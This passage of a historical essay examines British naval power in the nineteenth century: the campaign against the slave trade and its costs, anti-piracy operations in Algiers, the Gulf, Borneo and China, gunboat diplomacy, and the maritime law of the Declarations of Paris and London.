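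Pressure on the buyers' governments clearly did more than patrols off Africa. Using new archival data, the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan find that the patrols had at best a modest effect and that the big drop came with Brazil's law of 1850, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. But the 80 per cent figure is generous to Britain, because it gives Britain full credit for a Brazilian ban that depended on Brazilian officials and for the end of the Cuban trade, which also depended on Lincoln's treaty and on officials in Cuba who finally began to enforce the law.

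### What became of the people freed

The 1807 Act required officials to put the people they freed into the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Their treatment depended on where the ship landed. Nearly 100,000 people came ashore at Freetown. The colony sold the first 167 as "apprentices" in 1808, and the army conscripted more than a quarter of those who arrived before 1816. But Sierra Leone had spare land and no sugar plantations to staff. By 1818 only 9 per cent of the freed people in its census were apprentices, almost all of them children. Most of the others lived in new villages, often with people who spoke their language, and some who came from nearby went home.

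Britain became more coercive toward the Africans it freed from slave ships after it ended slavery in its own colonies, where former slaves were leaving the plantations. At first it offered Africans in Sierra Leone free passage to the Caribbean and a one-year contract. Few people volunteered after bad reports came back, so officials began sending newly freed people there directly and cut off food to those who refused. More than 30,000 people went to the British sugar colonies between 1842 and 1863.

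Conditions were worst in Cuba. The Havana court's cases brought 10,799 people there. Cuban governors eventually freed just over 2,000 of them, and Britain moved about 4,000 more, mainly to Trinidad. The rest stayed in forced labour until at least 1870. Unlike slaves in Cuba, they could not buy their freedom. Brazil hired out the people it had officially freed, often for longer than fourteen years, and released the last of them in 1864.

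### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that opposing the slave trade and slavery cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, Norway, the most generous aid donor of the late twentieth century, gave 1 per cent of its national income.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05 |
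| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slavers | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The lines add up to 1.95, which is more than the stated total by 0.17, the figure for exports to West Africa. The total may leave that line out, perhaps because those exports overlap with supplies to slavers.

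The evidence supports the first line, for the work of suppression itself, well. *How a narrative of black victimhood and white guilt has torpedoed a tribute* (Biggar, 2024), a polemic in praise of the campaign, quotes the historian David Eltis's figure of at least £250,000 a year. That was just over 0.05 per cent of national income in 1841. The cost was higher at the peak, when the squadron used 13 per cent of the navy's men. If it also used 13 per cent of a £7 million naval budget, it cost about £900,000 a year, or 0.2 per cent of national income.

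The larger items are much less certain. When a merchant gave up slaving, Britain lost income only to the extent that his ships, money and workers earned less in other uses. In a growing economy, many of them probably earned as much. The £20 million that Parliament granted slave owners in 1833 was a heavy charge on taxpayers, but many of the owners lived in Britain, so part of the money only moved from one Briton to another. The figure of 1.78 per cent is better read as an upper limit on what Britain gave up by abandoning slavery and the slave trade than as a measure of what it spent on policing the sea.

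Popular versions of the argument go further. The historian Alan Lester describes a *Sunday Times* column that claimed the navy's campaign had cost more than Britain ever earned from slaving. The writer Alex Renton complained that this was untrue, and the paper had to amend the column after he went to the press regulator.

About 5,000 Britons, including sailors, soldiers and officials, also died in the campaign, most of them from disease. The Admiralty put deaths in the squadron at 5 per cent in 1845 and 2 per cent in 1847, but the historian Philip Curtin thought the average was closer to 20 per cent.

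### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to religious conviction and a close balance between the parties. Its core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many believed God would punish the nation for slavery. They also saw slavery as part of the same corrupt order that kept them out of universities and public office. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about 21 per cent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were never more than 16 per cent of the vote apart, so neither could safely offend the Dissenters.

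The sugar duties show how far this influence went. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to let in foreign sugar on equal terms. The Conservatives sided with the abolitionists, thirty-three Whigs deserted, and the government fell. Parliament equalised the duties anyway in 1846. Protecting British colonial sugar had cost consumers at least £5 million a year, about twenty times Eltis's figure for suppression. Parliament ended this more expensive policy but kept up suppression, even though cheaper sugar encouraged the trade that the navy was trying to stop.

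Self-interest explains less of the campaign. Depriving Cuba and Brazil of slaves helped British planters in the West Indies, but by the late 1830s those planters had little political influence. Domingues da Silva and colleagues find that fewer than a third of the 156,000 freed Africans whose fate Britain could influence ever worked in the export industries of the British Caribbean. This is evidence against some historians' suspicion that Britain wanted them as plantation workers. Individual motives were still mixed. Rob McGregor, in a thesis on Palmerston, finds a sense of moral duty and real compassion alongside a wish to advance British trade and power.

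Gwee and Tan studied how members of Parliament voted on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor, as Marginal Revolution reports. The most serious attempt to end them came in 1850, when Hutt proposed to withdraw the ships from Africa and give up the treaties. He lost by 232 votes to 154. The Whigs and Liberals supported the patrols by 176 to 48, while the Protectionists, the Conservatives who had opposed free trade, voted against them by 89 to 33.

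The vote is an imperfect measure of conviction because Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign if they lost, and some Whigs may have supported the patrols to keep their party in office. The 33 Protectionists who supported the patrols had no such reason, since they opposed the government their votes helped to keep in power. Their votes are better evidence that principle mattered.

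## Piracy patrols, open sea lanes and gunboat diplomacy

Besides patrolling against the slave trade, the Royal Navy hunted pirates, charted coasts and forced weaker governments to trade or pay. One ship often did several of these jobs. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer, helped force China to open five ports to British merchants in 1842 and helped destroy a fleet of raiders off Borneo in 1849.

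### Algiers and the Persian Gulf

For centuries Algiers had captured European merchant ships and enslaved their crews or held them for ransom. Many governments paid it to leave their ships alone. In August 1816 Lord Exmouth took a British fleet and a Dutch squadron to Algiers and bombarded the city for nine hours. The attackers suffered nearly 900 casualties. Bret Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, notes that Exmouth had almost run out of ammunition when he threatened to resume the bombardment. The dey, the ruler of Algiers, did not know this, so he gave in and released more than a thousand captives, most of them Italians.

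British ships already had treaty protection from Algiers, so other countries' sailors gained most from the attack. But Algiers later resumed raiding, and stopped for good only after France conquered the city in 1830. Devereaux argues that navies suppress piracy in the long run by shutting down its bases on land. If so, a state that polices the sea will often end up controlling the coast too.

The Qawasim, a seafaring Arab confederation based at Ras al-Khaimah in the Persian Gulf, had attacked ships trading with British India and offered to protect British ships in return for tribute. In December 1819, officials in Bombay sent an expedition against them with help from Oman, their local rival. The expedition captured the Qawasim fleet and occupied Ras al-Khaimah, according to Scroll.in. The first Arab rulers signed a treaty on 8 January 1820.

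The treaty, as translated in the India Office Records, *File 3939/1926 Pt 6*, banned "plunder and piracy" forever but allowed acknowledged war, which it defined as war "proclaimed, avowed, and ordered by government against government". Arab ships had to fly a special flag and carry papers giving their name and size. In return, they could trade in British ports, according to *Treaties, &c. between Great Britain and Arab Chieftains of the Persian Gulf*. A British naval force stayed to enforce the terms.

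The rulers continued to fight one another at sea, which disrupted the pearl fishery they all depended on. In 1835 a British official arranged a truce for the pearling season. The rulers renewed it and made it permanent in 1853, giving up war at sea in return for protection against outside threats, as the Qatar Digital Library explains. Later treaties gave Britain control of the rulers' foreign relations.

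Historians disagree about whether the Qawasim were pirates. *From Pirate Coast to Trucial States*, by the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, describes the argument of Sultan al-Qasimi, the ruler of Sharjah and a member of the Qawasim's ruling family, that the British invented the charge to destroy a trade rival. The Kuwaiti sociologist Khaldoun al-Naqeeb argued similarly that the British called lawful resistance piracy. By contrast, Onley (2009) finds in *Britain and the Gulf Shaikhdoms, 1820-1971* that Britain did not impose its role as the Gulf's guardian by force. But he dates that role from 1835, after Britain had imposed the treaty of 1820 by force. The later truces gave the rulers something they wanted.

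### Paying for pirates by the head

James Brooke, an English adventurer, became raja of Sarawak in north-west Borneo in 1841. By 1849 he was also a British consul-general and the governor of Labuan, a nearby island with coal. He wanted the navy's help against the Saribas and Sekrang, Dyak peoples who raided along the coast. On the night of 31 July 1849, Brooke and Commander Farquhar of HMS *Albatross* ambushed a Saribas fleet returning from a raid. They had the *Nemesis* and about 2,500 Dyak allies in seventy boats.

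Irwin (1955) writes in *The Pirate Controversy* that the *Nemesis* drove straight through the Saribas boats and crushed men under its paddle wheels. The attackers destroyed 88 boats and killed about 300 men outright, and another 500 died later. Two of Brooke's local allies died, but no British sailors did.

Farquhar's force then claimed head money. Under an Act of 1825, the crews of naval ships earned £20 for each pirate they killed or captured, and £5 for each one who was present when the fight began but escaped. A court in Singapore certified 500 pirates at the higher rate and 2,140 at the lower, for a total of £20,700. Farquhar's share was £2,757.

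Crews were paid the same for capturing a pirate as for killing him, and £15 less if he escaped. They were paid nothing for patrols that kept pirates in port. They also had a reason to exaggerate the size of a pirate fleet, and they were often the only witnesses. HMS *Samarang* was surveying the islands of South-East Asia in 1844 when it fought some boats off Halmahera, east of Borneo. Its captain claimed 350 dead pirates, and the crew received £11,900. The local Dutch official counted 16 dead and 40 wounded, and Dutch accounts identified the boats as government vessels returning from a police patrol.

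Parliament had written the 1825 Act to deal with pirates in the West Indies, and head money had usually cost around £1,600 a year. On 11 February 1850, according to Hansard, Sir Francis Baring, the First Lord of the Admiralty, warned the Commons to expect a bill of about £100,000. Colonel Thompson, a Radical member, feared that officers would start asking, "Is there anybody we can kill for you under the name of pirates". He said they might find two tribes at war, join one side and call the other pirates.

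Hansard's *Pirates Head Money Repeal Bill* records that Lord Ellenborough told the Lords this had happened in Borneo. Earl Grey, the colonial secretary, answered with sworn statements from the raiders' victims. A sailor named Burut described more than a hundred boats attacking the town of Mato and burning two trading vessels, one carrying sago for Singapore. Grey also claimed that unarmed ships could now trade along a coast where none had dared to go five years earlier.

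Grey had the better evidence. Irwin points out that the Saribas attacked Malays, Chinese and other Dyaks along hundreds of miles of coast, and gave up piracy after the battle. Two commissioners who investigated Brooke in 1854 agreed that the Saribas and Sekrang were pirates, but one thought Brooke should not be able to call on the navy, because he fought alongside local allies with quarrels of their own. Brooke also gained from the navy's victories when, in 1853, the Sultan of Brunei ceded him the rivers where the Saribas and Sekrang lived.

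Layton argues in *Piratical States* that British officials rarely had to prove a charge of piracy. They called a whole community "piratical", which let them deny that it was a legitimate state and still hold its ruler responsible for sailors he might not control. The *Samarang* case fits this argument well, but the Saribas case fits less well because the raids were real. Even so, an officer who met a Saribas fleet could not easily tell raiding from war.

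In June 1850, Parliament replaced the old Act with the *Piracy Act, 1850* (Irish Statute Book). Under the new Act, courts decided whether the people attacked were pirates and how many there were, and the Admiralty then recommended a reward. The navy also had to return stolen goods to their owners, British or foreign, for a fee of one-eighth of their value.

### Charts and the Navigation Acts

By 1855 the Admiralty's catalogue listed nearly 2,000 charts. Britain sold its best surveys to foreigners because accurate charts also protected British cargoes and insurers. It could have kept them for its own ships, since a chart, unlike a sea lane without pirates, is easy to keep from a rival. Charts were also useful in war. In 1842 the survey officers Richard Collinson and Henry Kellett measured the depth of the Yangtze ahead of the fleet that attacked China.

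Britain opened its own ports more widely in 1849, when Parliament repealed most of the Navigation Acts. Since the seventeenth century these laws had reserved colonial trade and much of Britain's other trade for British ships. Defenders said the Acts trained seamen for the navy, and the repeal passed a key vote in the Lords by only ten votes. In 1850 the American clipper *Oriental* carried tea from Hong Kong to London in 97 days, on a route that had been closed to American ships a year earlier. Britain did not insist on equal treatment, and the United States kept its own coastal trade for American ships.

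### Steamers on Chinese rivers

British merchants paid for much of the tea they bought in China by selling Indian opium there, though Chinese law banned the trade. In 1839 Lin Zexu, an imperial commissioner, confined the foreign merchants at Canton to their quarter until they gave up more than 20,000 chests of opium, which he destroyed. Charles Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, had promised the merchants that their government would cover the loss. Palmerston sent a fleet to make China pay. In April 1840 the Commons rejected a motion against the government's conduct by only nine votes.

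Sailing warships could destroy Chinese forts along the coast, but the emperor could tolerate that for a long time. The rivers mattered more, but a large sailing ship could easily run aground or lose the wind there. The steamer *Nemesis* drew about six feet of water, carried a heavy gun at each end and could travel against the current. In January 1841 one of its rockets blew up a war junk near the mouth of the Pearl River. In March it went through shallow side channels towards Canton and destroyed several forts and nine junks on the way.

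The next summer about ten steamers towed sailing warships and transports up the Yangtze. On 21 July 1842 British and Indian troops stormed Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried grain from southern China to Beijing, so Britain now held a chokepoint deep inside the country. The fleet went on to threaten Nanjing, and on 29 August the emperor's envoys signed a treaty aboard the British flagship.

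China ceded Hong Kong and opened Canton, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to British merchants. It ended the monopoly of the licensed Chinese merchants at Canton and promised a fixed tariff. It also agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars: 6 million for the opium, 3 million for merchants' debts and 12 million for the cost of the war. A further treaty in 1843 put British subjects in China under British law and promised Britain any privilege that China gave another country. France and the United States obtained similar treaties in 1844 without fighting.

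The treaty did not legalise opium, and the smuggling continued. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Destruction of Chuiapoo's pirate fleet, 30 September 1849* notes that opium on British ships made piracy more profitable, so the navy was partly dealing with a problem that British trade had made worse. In October 1849 British ships, with help from Vietnamese troops, destroyed 58 of the pirate Shap-ng-tsai's 64 junks, and officers reported 1,700 dead. China probably accounts for much of the 1850 head-money bill, since the Borneo battle made up only about a fifth of it.

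Kwan (2019) argues that Britain used piracy to justify infringing Chinese sovereignty. London was more cautious than its officials in Hong Kong. *Maritime raiding, international law and the suppression of piracy* says that London rejected many of their proposals because international law made the Chinese government responsible for its own waters. Chinese officials also found the British useful and took custody of pirates the navy had captured. The patrols may not have been decisive. *Piracy on the China Coast* (1965) attributes the decline of piracy there more to the steamship than to the Royal Navy.

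### Don Pacifico

David Pacifico, a Jewish merchant in Athens, was a British subject because he came from Gibraltar. At Easter 1847 a mob wrecked his house. He claimed about £31,500 from the Greek government, of which only about £4,900 was for the house and its contents. The rest was for lost papers that he said proved Portugal owed him money. Palmerston took up the claim along with several others, including one for a British historian's land, which the Greek king had taken for the palace garden.

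In January 1850 Admiral Sir William Parker brought the Mediterranean fleet to Greece. The British envoy gave the Greek government 24 hours to pay, and when it refused, Parker blockaded Piraeus, the port of Athens, and seized government ships, then merchant ships. France and Russia, which had guaranteed Greek independence together with Britain, protested that Britain had not consulted them. France tried to mediate and agreed terms with Palmerston in London in April. Word did not reach Athens in time, and the British envoy forced Greece to accept harsher terms. France recalled its ambassador.

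The Lords condemned Palmerston's policy by a majority of 37. His supporters then asked the Commons to approve it, and on 25 June, the day the new Piracy Act became law, he defended himself for more than four hours. Palmerston argued that a Roman had been safe anywhere if he could say he was a Roman citizen, and that a British subject should be able to count on "the watchful eye and the strong arm of England". William Gladstone replied that Roman citizens had belonged to a conquering people with rights that others lacked, and asked whether Britain wanted that position. Palmerston won by 310 votes to 264. A commission in Lisbon later valued Pacifico's Portuguese claims at £150.

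Palmerston's principle applied mainly to weak countries. Britain had already backed down over boarding American ships, and it would almost certainly not have blockaded New York over one man's property claim.

Force did not always work as easily as it had in Greece. In August 1863 a British squadron went to Kagoshima, in southern Japan, to demand compensation from the lord of Satsuma, whose men had killed a British merchant. The squadron seized three of his steamers, came under fire from his batteries and burned much of the town, then withdrew with more than sixty casualties. Satsuma later paid and began buying British arms. In July 1882 British ironclads bombarded the forts at Alexandria during a nationalist revolt, after the French squadron had sailed away rather than join in. The bombardment did not give Britain control of Egypt, so Britain landed an army, which stayed for decades.

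### Does open trade need one strong state?

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his account, a stabiliser kept its market open to other countries' goods, lent abroad in bad times and supplied cash in a panic. Later writers turned this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open trade needs one dominant state willing to pay for it.

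Suppose safe seas are worth 100 a year to all trading states together, and patrols cost 15. A state with a quarter of the trade gains 25, so it will pay for the patrols even if nobody else helps. A state with a tenth of the trade gains only 10, so it won't pay for them alone. But two states of that size gain 20 between them, so they could share the cost if they trusted each other. The political scientist Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that a small group of states can do the leader's job. Britain and the Netherlands did so at Algiers.

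British taxpayers paid most of the cost of the Royal Navy, which fits the theory. But the *Nemesis* belonged to the East India Company, whose revenue came largely from Indian taxpayers, and the company's own fleet did much of the patrolling in the Gulf. China paid for the war that opened its ports. A leader that can make others pay may provide more "order" than other states want, and may shape it to suit its own interests.

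The gains were also uneven. Denmark charged a toll on ships entering the Baltic until 1857, which Devereaux uses as an example of states exploiting their position at chokepoints. Even with its naval supremacy, Britain joined other trading nations in buying Denmark out to end the toll, and paid about a third of the price. Yet Britain burned the boats of the Qawasim, who had also asked passing ships for money. Denmark had an old legal claim to its toll, but it was also a European state on friendly terms with others.

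Trade was not always open to everyone, even on coasts the navy had made safer. An 1847 treaty gave British merchants the right to trade in Brunei's territory. When Robert Burns, a grandson of the poet, went there to mine antimony, Brooke told the local chiefs to expel him. Irwin thinks Burns may well have been a scoundrel but doubts that Brooke had the authority to decide who could trade.

The theory explains tariffs least well. Britain cut its own tariffs and used force, or the threat of it, to keep them low in China and Japan. It had no such power over industrial countries. The United States raised its tariffs in the 1860s, Germany in 1879 and France in 1892, while Britain still had the strongest navy. Timothy McKeown, another political scientist, argued in 1983 that Britain had made little effort to bring European tariffs down even at the height of its power.

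World trade grew more than twentyfold between 1820 and 1913, but it is hard to say how much of this the navy caused. The economist Douglass North argued in 1968 that shipping became cheaper before 1850 largely because piracy declined, which let merchant ships carry fewer guns and smaller crews. Knick Harley later disputed North's figures and found that freight rates fell most after 1850, with metal hulls and steam. David Jacks and Krishna Pendakur (2010) doubted that cheaper shipping explained much of the late-century trade boom and gave more weight to rising incomes.

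Opening China's ports did less for British industry than merchants had hoped. A Hong Kong official reported in 1852 that sales of British manufactures in China had fallen since 1844. Richard Cobden, the free-trade campaigner, had told the Commons in the head-money debate that Lloyd's had seen no appreciable rise in the cost of insuring ships to the East. He took this as evidence that Borneo's raiders had not been attacking British ships. Burut and other local sailors had far more to fear from the raiders, and probably gained more from the patrols than British shipowners did.

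## Legal limits on blockade and capture, from the Declaration of Paris to the Declaration of London

The Royal Navy could search foreign merchant ships in wartime without a treaty, and until 1815 Britain insisted on taking enemy goods even when they were on neutral ships. It also authorised privateering by issuing letters of marque, licences that let private owners arm ships and keep much of what they captured.

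Neutral merchants resented the procedure as well as the losses. Earl Grey described it in the Lords on 22 May 1856, according to Hansard, relying on what the Admiralty judge Stephen Lushington had told him about the French wars. A British officer boarded a neutral ship and read its papers. If he doubted who owned any of the cargo, he sent the ship to a British port to await a court's decision. When the court cleared the goods, it compensated the owners in fewer than one case in 500 and often charged them costs. The system also worked poorly. One neutral had protected £1.7 million of goods for the Dutch East India Company by claiming they were his own.

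Britain also declared blockades that it did not enforce. Lord Clarendon, the foreign secretary, told the Lords that in 1793 Britain had proclaimed all French ports blockaded without sending a single ship. The Baltic states twice formed leagues to defend neutral trade, and Britain answered the second by attacking the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1801. Grey thought the United States went to war in 1812 mainly because British captains took seamen off American ships and harassed the ships' owners with searches. Brinkman (2024), in *Sea Power and Strategy*, takes from Corbett the general rule that neutrals become more likely to turn into enemies as a state at war gains command of the sea.

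### Four rules and a cargo of cotton

On 8 April 1856, while the powers that had made peace after the Crimean War were still in Paris, the French foreign minister, Count Walewski, proposed that they agree on maritime law. Seven of them signed the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* eight days later. The declaration, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) republishes, has four short rules.

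Suppose Britain and France had gone to war a few years later, while a Danish ship was carrying Brazilian cotton to Le Havre for a French merchant. Denmark was neutral and had joined the Declaration. Under the old British practice, a British warship would have taken the ship into port, a court would have condemned the cotton, and the captain would have collected his freight money and left. Under the Declaration's second rule, a neutral flag protected enemy goods unless they were contraband, so the cotton would have gone on to Le Havre.

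Now suppose a Danish merchant owns the cotton and has put it on a French ship. Britain could seize the ship before and after 1856, but its courts had always returned neutral goods like these. France had confiscated neutral goods found on British ships. The third rule required both countries to return them.

If Britain proclaims a blockade of Le Havre, the fourth rule lets its warships capture the Danish ship and its cotton for trying to get in, but only if enough warships are off the port to close it.

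The first rule abolished privateering. If the cotton were on a British ship bound for Liverpool, the French navy could still capture it, but a private shipowner from Saint-Malo could not.

Lord Colchester, who moved a censure of the government in the Lords, admitted that the third and fourth rules were consistent with existing British law. Britain had in effect traded its claim to enemy goods on neutral ships for an end to privateering. It could still stop and search the Danish ship for contraband, which the Declaration did not define. The rules bound only states that joined. More than fifty eventually did, and lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists 65.

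### Why the strongest navy agreed

The alliance with France is part of the answer. Before 1854, France spared enemy goods on neutral ships but took neutral goods on enemy ships, while Britain did the reverse. If each fleet had kept to its own rule against Russia, neutral trade would have faced both kinds of seizure, so each government waived its harsher claim for the war. Lord Derby, the Conservative leader, accepted the wartime waiver but objected to making it permanent. The alliance does much less to explain why Britain made it permanent after the war. Clarendon wrote to Walewski on 11 April that Britain agreed, but that they had to choose their words carefully because all the English lawyers were against the principle.

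In *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014), the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer calls the Declaration an aggressive and successful British move against privateering, the main American weapon in any war with Britain. The United States had a small navy but 5.3 million tons of merchant shipping, much of which its owners could have armed. Piggott (1919), in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, found that as recently as early 1854 the tsar had sought American consent to issue Russian letters of marque to American citizens. Clarendon told the Lords that steam had made privateers more dangerous, because most British trade still went in sailing ships, which even a small steamer could catch.

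Lord Hardwicke objected, correctly, that the Americans would never give up privateering. William Marcy, the American secretary of state, offered to do so only if navies also stopped capturing private property at sea, which would have ended Britain's power to seize enemy merchant ships. Lemnitzer argues in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) that the ban worked without an American signature because it closed most of the world's ports to privateers. Privateers could not make money without somewhere to sell their captures. Sweden and Denmark had already announced in January 1854 that they would refuse entry to privateers, and the Declaration made this policy nearly universal.

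Clarendon also asked the Lords to imagine Britain as a neutral. If France fought the United States, a French cruiser might stop a Liverpool ship in the Channel and take it to Le Havre to search its cargo for American property. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet and would have the most to lose from its own old rule. Lord Carnarvon replied that Britain had joined nearly every great European war since 1688, and Clarendon had conceded that it was seldom neutral. The record up to 1856 supported Carnarvon, but over the next half-century Britain stayed out of one war after another between maritime states, which strengthened Clarendon's case.

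The influence of free-trade beliefs is harder to judge. Clarendon presented the Declaration of Paris as a natural step after Britain had dropped its protective duties and its monopoly of colonial trade. But free-traders disagreed about it. Richard Cobden wanted to go further and protect all private property at sea. Hansard records that John Stuart Mill, the leading liberal economist of the day and then a member of Parliament, asked the Commons in 1867 to reconsider what Britain had given up.

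Britain may also have given up little by the concession. The Duke of Argyll argued that even a weak navy could seize enemy goods on neutral ships, but only a strong one could close the enemy's ports, so Britain had kept blockade, the weapon that suited it best. Hardwicke complained that Britain had paid Russia £17 million for goods during the war because neutrals could carry them. Argyll answered that the navy had blockaded every Russian port and that the trade had gone overland through Prussia, where no rule about ships could have stopped it.

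Argyll's case is strong against Russia and weaker against France. Hardwicke pointed out that France could lay up its merchant ships, put their crews into its navy and let neutrals carry its trade. To stop that, Britain would have had to search American ships on a large scale, and Clarendon doubted that the Americans would accept this. In December 1853 the Swedish foreign minister had told a British diplomat that Britain would be at war with the United States within six months if it tried. The right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships was therefore least useful in the kind of war where Britain would have most wanted it. Giving it up in exchange for the abolition of privateering looks like a good bargain, whichever motive came first. The Lords rejected the censure by 156 votes to 102.

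### Britain as a neutral, 1861 to 1865

Britain was soon the most important neutral in a large naval war. In April 1861 the Confederacy, the slave states that had left the United States, invited privateers to attack northern shipping, and President Lincoln declared a blockade of the southern coast. The North now saw some benefit in the ban on privateers and offered to join the Declaration. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* describes how the offer failed. Britain would accept it only with a statement that the agreement would not affect the war already under way, and Lincoln's government refused to sign on those terms.

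Britain declared itself neutral in May, which gave the Confederacy the rights of a state at war, and in June it barred both sides from bringing captured ships into British ports. Confederate privateering faded within about a year. The northern blockade was a major cause, but the closing of British ports to captured ships fits Lemnitzer's account of how the ban on privateering worked.

The blockade was a harder test of British self-interest. Lancashire's mills depended on southern cotton, and by the end of 1862 nearly half a million people in the cotton districts were living on relief. The North had to close about 3,500 miles of coast and at first had few ships. Most fast steamers that tried to get through succeeded. Britain could have called the blockade ineffective under the fourth rule of the Declaration of Paris and sent its merchant ships in under escort. Instead, the foreign secretary,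 Lord John Russell, now Earl Russell, said in February 1862 that a blockade was lawful if it put ships in evident danger when they entered or left a port.

This generous reading suited Britain as a naval power, since it expected to be the blockader in most future wars and would want neutrals to be equally generous. Northern courts also gave Britain a useful precedent, known as the doctrine of continuous voyage, when they condemned cargoes on British ships bound for neutral Nassau, in the British Bahamas, on the ground that the goods were ultimately going to the South. British merchants were furious, but their government hardly protested.

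Britain protested when the North went beyond searching ships. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and took off two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release and sent about 11,000 troops to Canada. Lincoln's government, which could not risk a second war, let the men go.

Britain was less careful about its duties as a neutral. In July 1862 a new steamer left Laird's yard at Birkenhead before an order to detain it arrived. It picked up guns in the Azores and, as the Confederate warship *Alabama*, captured more than sixty northern merchant ships. The *Alabama* was a commissioned naval vessel, so the ban on privateers did not apply to it. Frightened American owners sold or transferred hundreds of ships to foreign flags, mostly British, and Britain's lead as a carrier grew. The government did stop two ironclads that Laird was building for the Confederacy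 in 1863. In 1872 an international tribunal at Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders, and Britain paid. Britain had good reason to want strict rules on what neutrals could build for countries at war, because in its next war a neutral's shipyards could have built raiders for its enemies.

### Wheat for Rotterdam

The Declaration of Paris had left contraband undefined, and this hurt Britain in 1904, when it was neutral in the war between Russia and Japan. Russia treated food and raw cotton as contraband, and its cruisers sank a British steamer, the *Knight Commander*, rather than take it to a prize court. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Britain proposed to abolish contraband altogether. Most delegations agreed, but France, Germany, Russia and the United States did not.

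The conference did produce a plan for an International Prize Court, which would hear appeals from the courts of states at war. It also adopted a convention that set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, to try to stop governments from reviving privateering under another name. The naval historian Michael Crawford notes that the United States joined neither this convention nor the Declaration of Paris, although it had not commissioned a privateer since the War of 1812.

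An appeal court needed agreed law, so Britain called ten naval powers to London in December 1908. By February they had drafted the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), usually known as the Declaration of London. It sorted goods into three lists:

| List | Examples | When a state at war could seize the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | rifles, explosives made for war, armour plate | if bound for enemy territory, even through a neutral port |
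| Conditional contraband | food, fuel, clothing, railway stock | if bound for the enemy's forces or government, and not landed first at a neutral port |
| Free list | raw cotton, rubber, metal ores, fertiliser | never as contraband |

The thousand bales of cotton would now have been open to capture only under a blockade. The Spectator (1909) welcomed the inclusion of nearly all the raw materials of Britain's major industries on the free list.

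The Declaration of London's rules on food suited Britain less well. If a neutral ship was carrying wheat from New York to Rotterdam for the German army, a British warship had to let it pass because the Netherlands was neutral, even if barges were waiting to take the wheat up the Rhine. Wheat for Britain had to land at a British port, and a German cruiser could seize it on the way if it was meant for the British government or forces. A court could presume that it was if the consignee was at a port serving as a military base, and critics feared that Germany would call almost any large British port a base. The Declaration also let a warship sink a neutral ship that was liable to condemnation if taking it into port would endanger the warship. This mattered to Britain because it imported most of its bread grain.

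The blockade rules favoured the same side. A blockading fleet could not bar access to neutral ports or capture a ship bound for one, wherever the cargo went next. The doctrine of continuous voyage that Britain had tolerated in the 1860s survived only for absolute contraband.

In 1911 the Liberal government introduced a Naval Prize Bill to set up the appeal system. The Spectator reported that Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons the navy was strong enough to guarantee the food supply. The Commons passed the Bill by 172 to 125. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said the Bill did not commit Britain to ratify the Declaration, adding "if others hang back we can do the same", according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Prize Bill* (1911).

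The Lords rejected the Bill on 12 December by 145 to 53. The Spectator reports that Lord Selborne complained Britain would have no more votes on the fifteen-judge court than a small South American state. He exaggerated, since the eight largest powers would always have had a judge sitting while the smaller ones took turns. But Britain could still have lost an important case. Lord Lansdowne said that merchants were alarmed and that nobody knew what the Admiralty thought. The Declaration of London never came into force.

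### Who could hold Britain to its promises

Without an international court, a neutral merchant who lost his cargo to the Royal Navy had to sue in a British court. Earl Grey told the Lords in 1856 that the Admiralty courts treated the government's Orders in Council as law. So if the government decided to break the Declaration of Paris, the merchant could expect little help from the judges.

British politicians often talked of withdrawing from the Declaration of Paris. Hansard records that in 1871 a peer presented petitions against its validity from Birmingham, Bolton and other towns. In 1875 Alexander Baillie-Cochrane, a Conservative, moved in the Commons that Britain should leave, and *The Declaration of Paris of 1856* (Bowles, 1900) still argued for leaving. No government withdrew, even when critics of the Declaration were prime minister. Derby, who had called it the "Clarendon Capitulation",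 was prime minister twice after 1856. Disraeli, whom Hansard quotes as saying that Britain had given up "the cardinal principle of our Maritime Code", was prime minister when Baillie-Cochrane moved his motion.

Their restraint in office is decent evidence that the promise had some effect, though withdrawing in peacetime would have offended other states and brought no immediate benefit. Some states also followed the rules when fighting countries that had not joined the Declaration. Britain and France applied them against China in 1860. In 1898 the United States and Spain, both still outside the Declaration, followed its rules on neutral goods in their war with each other, and neither sent out privateers.

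Britain never had to observe these limits in a war for its survival between 1856 and 1914, because it fought no major naval power in those years. Derby had said in 1856 that he hoped Britain would drop the Declaration of Paris once it felt the "stern exigencies of war", and after 1914 Britain abandoned most of the limits.

Only other states could have punished Britain for breaking its word. Hansard records that William Lindsay, a shipowner and member of Parliament, warned the Commons in 1862 that if Britain did so in a war with France, other signatories might side with France. By 1914 the neutral with the most power to object was the United States, which had never signed the Declaration of Paris. It could have cut off supplies or escorted its own merchant ships. Coogan (1981), in *The End of Neutrality*, argues that President Wilson instead favoured Britain so heavily early in the war that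 the United States gave up its legal standing as a neutral.

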